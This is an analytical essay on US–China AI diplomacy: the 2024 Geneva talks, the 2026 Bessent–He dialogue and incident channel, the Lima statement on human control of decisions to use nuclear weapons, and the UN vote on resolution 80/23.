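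If the company reports it, an official in Washington must decide whether to warn Beijing. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorized access to a system in the other country is a likely trigger for a warning, which would mean the official should send one at once. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a break-in that delayed a few appointments might not qualify.

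The official in Beijing who receives the message has the harder job of deciding whether to believe the incident was an accident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning could help, but only if someone with technical knowledge is there to answer questions. Triolo thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.

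Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both presidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. A serious AI accident could plausibly be handled through either the AI channel or the military one, so officials will have to decide which to use.

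### The new dialogue beside the old one

| Point | Geneva channel, 2024 | 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Lead bodies | China's Foreign Ministry; US State Department and National Security Council | Vice Premier He Lifeng; US Treasury |
| Level | Director-general; acting envoy and senior director | Vice premier; cabinet secretary |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Talks that also covered trade and investment |
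| Stated mandate | Woodside, November 2023; in the American account, to address the risks of advanced AI | Beijing and Washington summits, 2026; to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Agenda | Risk, safety and governance; China also complained about US restrictions | Incident warnings and shared threats, with model testing added by Washington; export controls left out |
| Name | Beijing: intergovernmental dialogue on AI; Washington: US–PRC talks on AI | Beijing: China-U.S. AI Dialogue, also "intergovernmental dialogue"; Washington: SI Dialogue |
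| How officials count it | "First meeting" (Beijing) | "First" dialogue (China's commerce ministry); "new" dialogue (Bessent) |

The biggest change is who runs the talks. In 2024 diplomats and security officials did, and in Geopolitechs's view Beijing saw the channel partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like the earlier climate talks. In 2026 the talks went to Bessent and He, who were already negotiating over tariffs. They had met near Seoul only days before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, so they had a working relationship before the presidents agreed to talk about AI. 聯合新聞網 reported that staff were preparing the November round within the framework for trade consultations.

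The new leads are also several ranks more senior. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can settle things that a department head would have to refer upwards, and they have regular reasons to meet. But AI shared the New York meeting with trade and investment, while the Geneva meeting covered only AI. The time given to AI in New York is not public. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too. The Geneva channel had the opposite problem, because no one had a reason besides AI to hold the next meeting.

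Both governments now raise misuse of AI as a concern, which may help the dialogue. In Geneva it had been an American complaint, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes Xi proposing in September 2026 that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Bessent had made this easier in May by talking about misuse by non-state actors, which neither government has reason to defend.

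Export controls remained an issue, and Roytburg described looser controls as one of Xi's top requests that week. But Chinese officials could now press for them in other meetings with some of the same Americans.

Both sides still made accusations outside the talks. On 20 November, Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding but also called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks.

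### Second round or new start

The best evidence for a revival is that China's Foreign Ministry, which ran the Geneva talks, has again used Beijing's name for that channel. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the new arrangement reflected the narrower American approach to AI safety. Guo did not answer directly, but repeated China's position from Geneva that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. He also said China was willing to "maintain exchanges" with Washington through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* puts it in English. The Chinese name, *rengong zhineng zhengfujian duihua*, appears in *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*, a report by the Hong Kong news agency 中評社.

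Some coverage connected the 2026 dialogue with the Biden-era one as early as May. 世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*, on the website of the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, explained the announcement by describing the Biden-era mechanism of the same name. It reported that the presidents had agreed to *zhankai* ("launch" or simply "conduct") a dialogue. The English "launch" may make the May announcement sound more like a fresh start than it did in Chinese. The newsletter on Chinese AI safety also wrote of "restarting talks".

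This evidence is suggestive but thin. The phrase "intergovernmental dialogue on AI" would fit any official talks on the subject. Xi's remark on 24 September that the two sides could "continue AI dialogue" does not help much either, since he made it four days after the New York meeting and could easily have been referring to that meeting.

The case for replacement rests on how the two governments described the dialogue. Both September texts refer to establishing a dialogue, and governments do not normally establish something they think they already have. Bessent called it new. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first. Beijing had already described the Geneva meeting that way and promised a second round, so the ministry could easily have presented New York as that round.

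Global Times did not list the ministry among the Geneva participants, so when ministry officials called this the first AI dialogue, they may have meant only the first on their own track. The Foreign Ministry could have given a different number, but Guo's reported answers in May and September don't include one.

Two of the other differences are only limited evidence of a break with Geneva. Trump wanted "super intelligence" in all US government documents, so a revived Geneva channel would have got the new American name too. Governments also move existing dialogues between ministries, so the switch to the Treasury would not be decisive if either side had said it was continuing the earlier work.

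On balance, the 2026 dialogue replaced the Geneva channel. Washington and Beijing assigned discussion of AI risks to different officials under a new agreement, and the old arrangement stayed unused. It had probably lapsed by then, so the new dialogue filled a gap. This conclusion is more certain for Washington, where Bessent said the dialogue was new, than for Beijing, where the Foreign Ministry kept the old name. If Beijing numbered a later meeting so that Geneva counted as the first, the case for a revival would be much stronger.

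## What the Lima statement says and leaves out

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision ...". The Lima statement consists only of that clause. Beijing published almost identical words in English, so the two governments agree on what the presidents affirmed. But later descriptions are often broader than the text, and commentators still disagree about whether the statement was worth a year of diplomacy.

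### The American and Chinese wording

The table compares the AI passage in the American readout with the same passage in the two English accounts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Clause | White House | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese overview, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | The leaders affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety | Absent | They affirmed the need to deal with AI risks and make AI safer |
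| Cooperation | Improve international cooperation; promote AI for good for all | Enhance international cooperation; promote AI for good for all | Enhance international cooperation; promote AI "for good and for all" |
| Nuclear use | They "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision | They "stressed" the same need | They "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully; develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Consider the risks seriously; adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

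The ministry first wrote "stressed", but this means little because its second text has "affirmed". The Chinese clause is ambiguous. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, it reads *ying weichi you renlei kongzhi hewuqi shiyong de jueding*. The ministry translated this as maintaining human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the grammar also allows "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". On that reading, humans would have to control the use itself and not only the decision. The ministry's English matches the American sentence, so the two sides very likely negotiated the narrower reading.

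None of these texts mentions AI in the nuclear clause. A short English report from Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds it by referring to human control "instead of AI". That wording is a fair paraphrase in a passage about AI, but it narrows the commitment because a machine can fire a missile without using AI.

The Lowy Institute suggested that the nuclear line's placement at the end of the main body of the Chinese readout might reflect Chinese reluctance. This is weak evidence, because the Chinese readout covered AI last among its topics, and the White House also put the nuclear sentence after the one on cooperation. At most, the order suggests that AI ranked low in Beijing's account of the meeting.

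The sentence on military AI commits the two governments to even less. It implies that both will keep developing AI for their armed forces and calls only for caution. It does not name any weapon they must avoid or test they must carry out. The American version refers to a manner of developing the technology, while the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to an attitude, which is even harder for outsiders to check.

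### How China came to agree

The United States had made a broader commitment on its own before it sought one from China. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an article on the failure to reach a nuclear agreement at Woodside, traces the American position to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. In the review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It made a similar commitment with Britain and France.

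In February 2023 the United States included the same idea in a draft declaration on military AI it hoped other countries would endorse. By November it had removed the provision. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that many governments welcomed it, but that the subject needed much more discussion and the provision might have become a "stumbling block". Lawfare could not establish which governments had objected, though China was evidently not the only cautious one.

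Sullivan had also suggested a broad agreement among the nuclear powers. According to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he proposed requiring a human in the loop for the "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons.

Before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents were about to make a pledge on AI in nuclear command. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought the subject ideal because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons. The presidents made no pledge and set up no formal discussions of the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi.

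Lawfare offers several reasons for Chinese caution. The two countries had barely discussed military AI with each other. The United States had already bound itself and would have given up nothing, so Beijing may have seen little to gain by joining. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Sullivan later added that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would have put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

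On 2 May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean of the State Department told reporters that Washington "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia (The Japan Times, 2024). That summer Chhabra, one of the American chairs in Geneva, said that every country should accept the principle, and the White House disclosed that China had refused.

China refused again in September, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that 60 of about 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it. Russia was not invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Experts told GZERO that China had indicated at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so directly in an official statement.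 Xi agreed to such a statement in Lima two months after the Seoul summit.

In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since Woodside. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024), he declined to speak for Beijing and left the reporter to infer the explanation. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

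The wording suggests one possible explanation.

| Text | Human role | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "Human in the loop" | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision |
| US–British–French commitment | "Human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "Human control and involvement" | "All actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
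| Lima statement, November 2024 | "Human control" | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The Lima wording is the narrowest of the four because it omits "informing" and "executing". In the American and allied texts, "informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" covers what happens after the leader gives the order. China may therefore have refused a broad commitment in Seoul and accepted a narrow one in Lima without changing its position. This is an inference, and other explanations are possible. For example, Xi may have preferred to make the concession to an American president in person rather than join a text others had drafted.

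Sullivan wrote in January 2026 that the negotiation took more than a year. A month later, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said it took nearly a year. Both figures roughly fit the twelve months between Woodside and Lima.

### What the commitment covers

In the Lima statement, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain" human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not promise any particular step to do so. The word "maintain" implies that humans already have this control, so neither government had to change anything. The statement also does not specify which human must decide. It could be a president, a general, or a submarine captain with authority to launch.

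The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear forces. It leaves out the satellites and radars that look for an attack, the officers and software that judge whether a signal is real, the planners who prepare targets and options, and the communications networks that carry the order to the crews who launch the weapons.

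Military interest in AI lies mainly in uses other than the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Her comparison found American and Chinese writing in favour of AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and supports keeping human judgement for critical decisions. None of these uses would conflict with the Lima statement, as long as a human still controlled the decision to launch.

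Many summaries overstate the Lima statement. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which would rule out most of the uses in Saltini's comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Lieutenant General Shanahan, treats the agreement as covering the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the Lima statement does not mention execution. Sullivan's later version, that the two countries "would ensure" that the decision never passed to an AI, turns an acknowledged need into a promise. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closer, describing humans as always making the "final decision".

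### Three hard cases

Suppose American satellites report incoming missiles, and an AI program ranks four possible responses. The president has six minutes to decide, and after two he approves the top-ranked option.

A leader who approves a program's recommendation has complied with the Lima statement, at least on its plain meaning, because a human made the decision. One could object that a person who approves a recommendation without understanding it does not control anything. Real control would mean that he had other options, knew enough to compare them and could have refused them all. But the presidents did not define control, so a government could honestly claim to have kept its word even if its leader approved whatever the program suggested.

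The objection would also apply to human advisers. A president who spends the same two minutes listening to a general depends heavily on the general, but few people would say that the general made the decision. If AI is different, it is because people may trust it too readily or find it harder to question. The Observer Research Foundation notes that Chinese strategic experts have worried about excessive trust in AI systems, and that having less time to decide makes misjudgement more likely.

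Now suppose there are no missiles, and an AI program in the early-warning system has mistaken a civilian rocket for an attack. The president believes the warning and orders a nuclear strike. The country has started a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the Lima commitment, because a human again made the decision.

The American, British and French formula would do better here, though perhaps only slightly. It would require a human to take part in producing a warning, because a warning informs the decision. A duty officer might compare the program's alert with radar data and see that nothing was coming, or he might trust the program and pass the alert on. Keeping AI out of early warning altogether is not obviously safer, because better information processing could reduce false alarms, as the Observer Research Foundation points out.

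The only part of the Lima agreement that might apply to the false warning is the separate sentence on military AI. A government that connected a poorly tested program to its warning system would not be acting prudently. But the two countries set no standard for testing, so neither could show that the other had fallen short. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that the next talks address this kind of problem, including AI errors and the risks that arise when people and AI systems make decisions together.

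The hardest case is an automatic response approved in advance. A government fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders, so it builds a system that launches its missiles if sensors detect nuclear explosions in the capital and all contact with the leadership stops. In peacetime, the president signs the order authorizing the system. Years later, both conditions are met and the system launches the missiles.

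The better reading is that the system breaks the commitment, because to "maintain" control most naturally means keeping it until the moment of use. Under this system, sensors determine whether the conditions for launch exist, and nobody can stop the launch if the sensors are wrong. The government could argue that a human decided to use nuclear weapons under those conditions and that the machine only carried out his decision. That argument is not absurd, and the text does not expressly exclude it.

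If the president had instead authorised surviving officers to launch, the commitment would be met, because officers are human. If the automatic system used only simple sensors and a timer, with no AI, the sentence in the official readouts would still apply to it. Under Xinhua's shorter version, which says "instead of AI", the government could argue that such a system was not covered.

### Whether it was worth having

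Sullivan conceded to reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, a point critics would later rely on. He worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in those fields. He said the two countries had to start somewhere, and human control was a good place.

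The best argument against the statement is that both countries would have done the same without it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader wants to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a democracy, a politician who proposed giving it to AI would face a public outcry and probably lose office. The article reports that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to let anyone or anything else decide, and the article cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as an example of rules that keep such decisions with the leader.

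Supporters can reply that each government knows its own intentions but has to guess at the other's. Chatham House thinks the statement helped by easing fears that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. A government with no wish to automate today might also change its mind if faster weapons left its leaders little time to decide, and its own officials could then point to what the president had affirmed.

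But the reassurance is limited, because a government secretly building an automatic system could easily have affirmed the same sentence. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* adds that the statement is not binding, that a more formal agreement would have to define autonomy, and that ideally every nuclear state would take part. These are fair criticisms of the text but weaker criticisms of the decision to negotiate it. The two governments needed a year to agree on a single sentence, and they were not going to agree to inspections of their launch systems, which would have exposed some of their best-kept secrets.

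Sullivan answers the charge that the agreement was too easy by pointing to China's long resistance. He wrote in January 2026 that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", but in the PBS interview a month later he called the agreement "relatively low hanging fruit". The remarks are compatible if he meant that the principle was simple and the diplomacy hard. Still, China's resistance is weak evidence of the agreement's value. Beijing may have held out because it distrusted the United States rather than because it had any interest in automated launches.

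The statement's value as a first step therefore depends mostly on whether it made later steps easier. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could do something about AI together. Chatham House also thought this was perhaps more important than the statement's content. The General Assembly later quoted the statement in resolution 80/23.

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the statement was sensible and important but doubts that it can serve as a model. He considers nuclear use "likely a class of one" because he can think of no other military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. He also expects China to resist any agreement that limits its development of AI, and thinks nobody could verify one.

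Some people in the AI industry drew the opposite lesson. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that insiders were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow agreements on particular risks, as Biden had done on nuclear weapons, instead of a single sweeping one. The incident channel is similarly narrow, but it does not contradict McGuire's view because it involves sharing warnings, not giving up a military use of AI. The Shenzhen understanding might contradict his view if it is as broad as Bessent reported.

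On the evidence from 2024 alone, the statement was a small but real diplomatic gain and a very limited safeguard. China publicly made a commitment it had refused to make in Seoul, but the statement did not address most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Any further step was up to the next administration, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had received no assurances from Trump's team that it would carry out even this step.

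## The UN vote on a resolution that quoted the Lima statement

In the autumn of 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and quoted the Lima statement in its preamble. The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained, although the two countries had made the Lima statement themselves. The American vote does not by itself show that the Trump administration had disowned what Biden affirmed in Lima, because the American delegation gave a different reason for it and, in the same statement, promised human control in broader terms than the Lima statement had.

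### From Mexico's draft to resolution 80/23

Mexico began consulting other governments on the resolution in July 2025. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate on 30 October, the Mexican delegate told the others "This is your text" and assured them that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body. Sixteen countries, none of which has nuclear weapons, backed the draft. Mexico submitted it with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, co-sponsored it.

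The consultations weakened the draft. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition on disarmament, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had withheld their support anyway. Switzerland, which also voted for it, praised Mexico for "better focusing and balancing the text". Both statements are in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

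A UN resolution opens with a preamble that gives the background and the sponsors' concerns. Numbered operative paragraphs then set out what the Assembly decides or asks for. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has nine preamble paragraphs and four operative ones.

In the seventh paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the Lima statement, the affirmation by China and the United States on 16 November 2024, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". At the UN, "taking note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. In the next paragraph, the Assembly also takes note of the British and French policy of keeping humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. It does not mention there that the United States has made the same commitment.

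Mexico's paraphrase of the Lima statement is slightly stronger than the original. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to" maintain human control, while the resolution records an affirmation "to" maintain it. The resolution also places the affirmation in the context of military AI, which the nuclear clause in the readouts does not mention. Neither change is large. The two governments never issued a joint text in Lima, so the resolution's paragraph, though written by other countries, is now the closest thing to a common official wording.

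The operative paragraphs go much further than Lima.

| Paragraph | What the Assembly does | Counterpart in Lima |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2 | Urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming this, and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use | None |
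| 3 | Stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures | None |
| 4 | Puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 | None |

The resolution uses the strong word "demands", although the UN body that voted on it can only make recommendations. The other paragraphs are milder. Under the second, states would tell other governments about their safeguards only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". RSIS (2026) notes that the third keeps any further work within existing disarmament forums.

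Unlike the Lima statement, the first paragraph of the resolution covers the AI program that mistakes a civilian rocket for an attack, because early-warning systems are part of NC3. A government that let such a program work unsupervised would be ignoring the Assembly's demand.

But the Assembly did not define oversight, so a government could claim to comply by having an officer pass on the program's output without checking it. Switzerland complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. The resolution therefore extends the Lima principle to many more systems without making it much more precise.

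### How countries voted

The First Committee voted on 31 October 2025, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives the date as 6 November. Delegations voted separately on two paragraphs and then on the whole draft. The full Assembly did the same on 1 December. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee, lists the totals in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

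| Vote (for–against–abstaining) | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States in committee | China in committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth paragraph of the preamble, on technical failings of AI | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 | Against | Abstained |
| Operative paragraph 4, on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 | Against | Abstained |
| Whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |

Nobody forced a vote on the paragraph about Lima, or on the one about British and French policy.

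No country with nuclear weapons voted for the draft in committee. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel (which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal) voted against, along with Argentina and Burundi. China, India and Pakistan abstained. This fits the Observer Research Foundation's view that the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limits what the resolution can achieve.

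Most of America's allies did not vote with it. The 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France all abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, while Australia voted in favour. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole text but voted to put the subject on the 2026 agenda, which suggests that they had doubts about this draft but were willing to discuss the subject again.

The sixth paragraph of the preamble lost more support than the rest. It warns that AI systems can malfunction, suffer intrusion or produce hallucinations (confident but false outputs), and that the results could be catastrophic. Switzerland abstained on it because it thought the wording confused ordinary computer risks with those specific to AI and might exaggerate the chance of an AI error directly causing a nuclear incident. This objection was technical and had little to do with the Lima statement,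 which may also be true of several of the 47 abstentions.

### What the Western nuclear powers said

After the committee vote, France read out a joint explanation for itself, Britain and the United States. The *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers nine drafts and has three sentences on this one. The three countries said that they had not been able to support the draft and that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

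The complaint about benefits accurately describes the text. The resolution mentions opportunities only in the last paragraph of the preamble, and only for disarmament, such as using AI to verify that a country has kept its promises. It does not mention that AI might spot a false alarm or give a leader more time to think.

Other countries shared this complaint but did not vote no. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance the risks of AI against its opportunities. Switzerland voted yes, though it said the text could have explained better how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war. The three nuclear powers must have cared more about the omission than Japan and Switzerland did, or had other objections as well.

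The three governments probably did not object to the principle of human control. Their own formula already covers how a leader is informed and how the leader's orders are carried out, so in practice it is close to the first operative paragraph. The second paragraph should also have suited them, because it presses governments that have not yet published such a policy. All three had made the commitment by 2022, so the obvious targets were Russia and China.

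The form of the resolution is a more likely obstacle. The three governments had chosen and worded their own commitment. In the resolution, countries without nuclear weapons demanded something similar of them and arranged to return to the matter a year later. The text begins by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. In the same joint statement, the three governments objected to several other disarmament drafts for ignoring the security situation, including the "nuclear weapons build-up of one nuclear-weapon State", which clearly meant China. They did not make that complaint about Mexico's draft, so whether it influenced this vote is a guess.

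The United States also had its own reasons. On 3 November its delegate told the committee that the administration wanted a more efficient UN, and asked sponsors to bring back their nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually. This may explain the American vote against the fourth paragraph, which scheduled another debate for the following year. Klare connects the vote to the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI, which the United States gave as its reason for opposing a separate resolution on military AI that session. That is plausible for the United States, but it does not explain the British and French votes, since neither country voted against the other resolution.

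### Whether the vote disowned the Lima statement

There is a case that the United States disowned the Lima statement. It voted against a General Assembly resolution that quoted its own pledge and called on others to make similar ones. Its allies were not pressing it to vote no, and it could have abstained, as most of them did. It then spoke twice, once through France and once through its own delegates, without mentioning Lima either time.

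Britain and France also voted no, even though the resolution cites their policy just as it cites the Lima statement. They reiterated that policy the same afternoon, so they plainly had not rejected it by voting no. This is the main problem for the argument that voting against the resolution meant rejecting every pledge it quotes.

The United States could have asked for a separate vote on the Lima paragraph. Delegations made many such requests that day, and the committee took 18 separate votes on paragraphs of a disarmament resolution proposed by Japan. Reaching Critical Will lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as having asked for votes on Mexico's draft or parts of it, but none of them asked for one on the Lima paragraph. This suggests that the US government was not determined to get rid of the pledge, though its delegation may simply have wanted to avoid a needless row with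 Beijing.

The same delegation was also willing to announce changes of policy. On 3 November it explained that it had voted against a resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty because some paragraphs conflicted with American policy or concerned matters still under review. It said it had abstained on Japan's resolution partly because of language about gender and the UN's development goals. If the administration had considered the Lima statement inconsistent with its policy, it would probably have said so when it listed these other disagreements.

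The commitment to human control that the United States shares with Britain and France is broader than the Lima statement. A country that keeps the allied commitment will almost certainly keep the Lima one as well. Read very literally, the allied wording covers only what happens before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, but no government would insist on humans at those steps and then let a machine choose whether to start a nuclear war.

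In the joint explanation, the United States repeated a policy it shares with Britain and France, but it still did not reaffirm the Lima statement it had made with China. That text's silence on Lima is easy to explain, because Britain and France had no part in the meeting there. The American statement of 3 November also left Lima out. This omission means slightly more, although the delegate did not discuss Mexico's draft in that statement and referred the committee to the joint explanation. The delegate also accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War and of refusing meaningful arms control, and a friendly reference to an agreement with Beijing would have weakened that speech.

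We can't tell from this vote how much of the American position was due to Trump, because the draft was new in 2025 and there is no earlier American vote to compare. A Democratic administration might also have voted no, since the British and French governments did, or it might have abstained out of attachment to a pledge it had negotiated.

On this evidence, the United States did not disown the Lima statement at the UN in 2025. It rejected the resolution but kept the principle, without making clear whether it still regarded the principle as something it had agreed with China. An American request to delete the paragraph quoting the statement, or a remark that the pledge belonged to the previous administration, would have suggested otherwise.

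### China's abstention

The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained, even though the text quoted the Chinese president's own affirmation in Lima. Because China also withheld its support, the American vote may not mean that the United States disowned the Lima statement.

Reaching Critical Will lists China among the delegations that explained their votes on the draft, but from the abstention alone we can only guess at its reasons. China may have abstained because of the resolution's scope. The first operative paragraph is closer to the broad Seoul text that China declined in 2024 than to the Lima statement. The second operative paragraph would also have China publish a policy on how it runs its nuclear command systems, which the Lima statement did not require.

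China may instead have abstained out of habit. During the same session it abstained on a broad resolution about speeding up nuclear disarmament, which the other four recognised nuclear powers all opposed. It also abstained on one about helping victims of nuclear weapons, which Russia, Britain and France opposed. Abstaining lets Beijing avoid new demands without opposing the developing countries that usually sponsor such texts. If so, China's vote had no more to do with the Lima statement than the American vote did.

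### Back on the agenda in 2026

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December, one of more than 60 First Committee texts it adopted that morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution's fourth paragraph ensured the subject would return in autumn 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) set noon on 15 October 2026 as the deadline for new drafts and scheduled the committee's votes for 30 October to 6 November.

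An agenda item leads to a new resolution only if a government submits one. In 2025 the committee received no proposals under three of its items. It is unconfirmed whether Mexico or any other government submitted a new draft on AI in NC3 in 2026, or how the United States and China voted on any such draft.

Any votes in 2026 could help show whether the Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen affected either government's position. The committee was due to finish on 6 November, almost two weeks before the summit, where the two leaders reached the understanding on human involvement in military action that Bessent reported. If the full Assembly again voted around the beginning of December, both governments would have voted on the same text before and after the summit. If the United States moved from no to abstention between the two votes, that would suggest the summit had made a difference, particularly if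 its delegation mentioned the agreement with China when explaining its vote. Two identical votes would be harder to interpret, since a government may still support a principle but dislike the resolution that contains it, as Britain and France showed in 2025.

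## Whether either government still holds to human control of nuclear use

In October 2025 the Trump administration restated American policy on human control of nuclear weapons, but did not mention that Biden and Xi had jointly affirmed the same principle in Lima. By Trump and Xi's November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Xi had said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, and Trump's officials had not withdrawn the American policy. But neither the Chinese account of the summit nor the declaration the two presidents signed that day refers to the Lima statement. After the summit, Bessent reported a new agreement on AI and military action, which sounds similar to the Lima statement but differs in scope and is much less well documented.

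Evidence that either country still wants humans in charge of nuclear use doesn't show that the pledge between them still holds, because a government can keep its own policy while letting a promise to another government lapse. If a Chinese diplomat learned that the United States was automating part of its launch system, he could quote what Biden affirmed with Xi. He couldn't use a Pentagon policy document in the same way, because it contains no promise to China.

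### American policy under Trump

The United States had put its policy of human control over nuclear use in writing before Trump returned to office. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the Pentagon to keeping a human in the loop. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, and the accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove that human. Two months later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action.

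The review and the memorandum predate the Lima meeting, so neither depended on anything Xi agreed to there. A new president can easily replace them with his own. Only Congress can change the act, although a declaration of policy does little to restrain an official who ignores it.

Trump's own officials restated the policy at the UN on 31 October 2025, in the joint explanation of vote with Britain and France, so the fate of each document matters less. They may have done so partly because delegations often reuse old language and the two allies would have wanted to keep the sentence. But the administration was willing to break with other nuclear precedents. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a scathing Newsweek commentary, notes that Trump had ordered the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. The United States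 had not carried out a full-scale underground test since 1992.

Trump's remarks about AI have mostly concerned regulation. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). He repeated the point to the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day he met Xi. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

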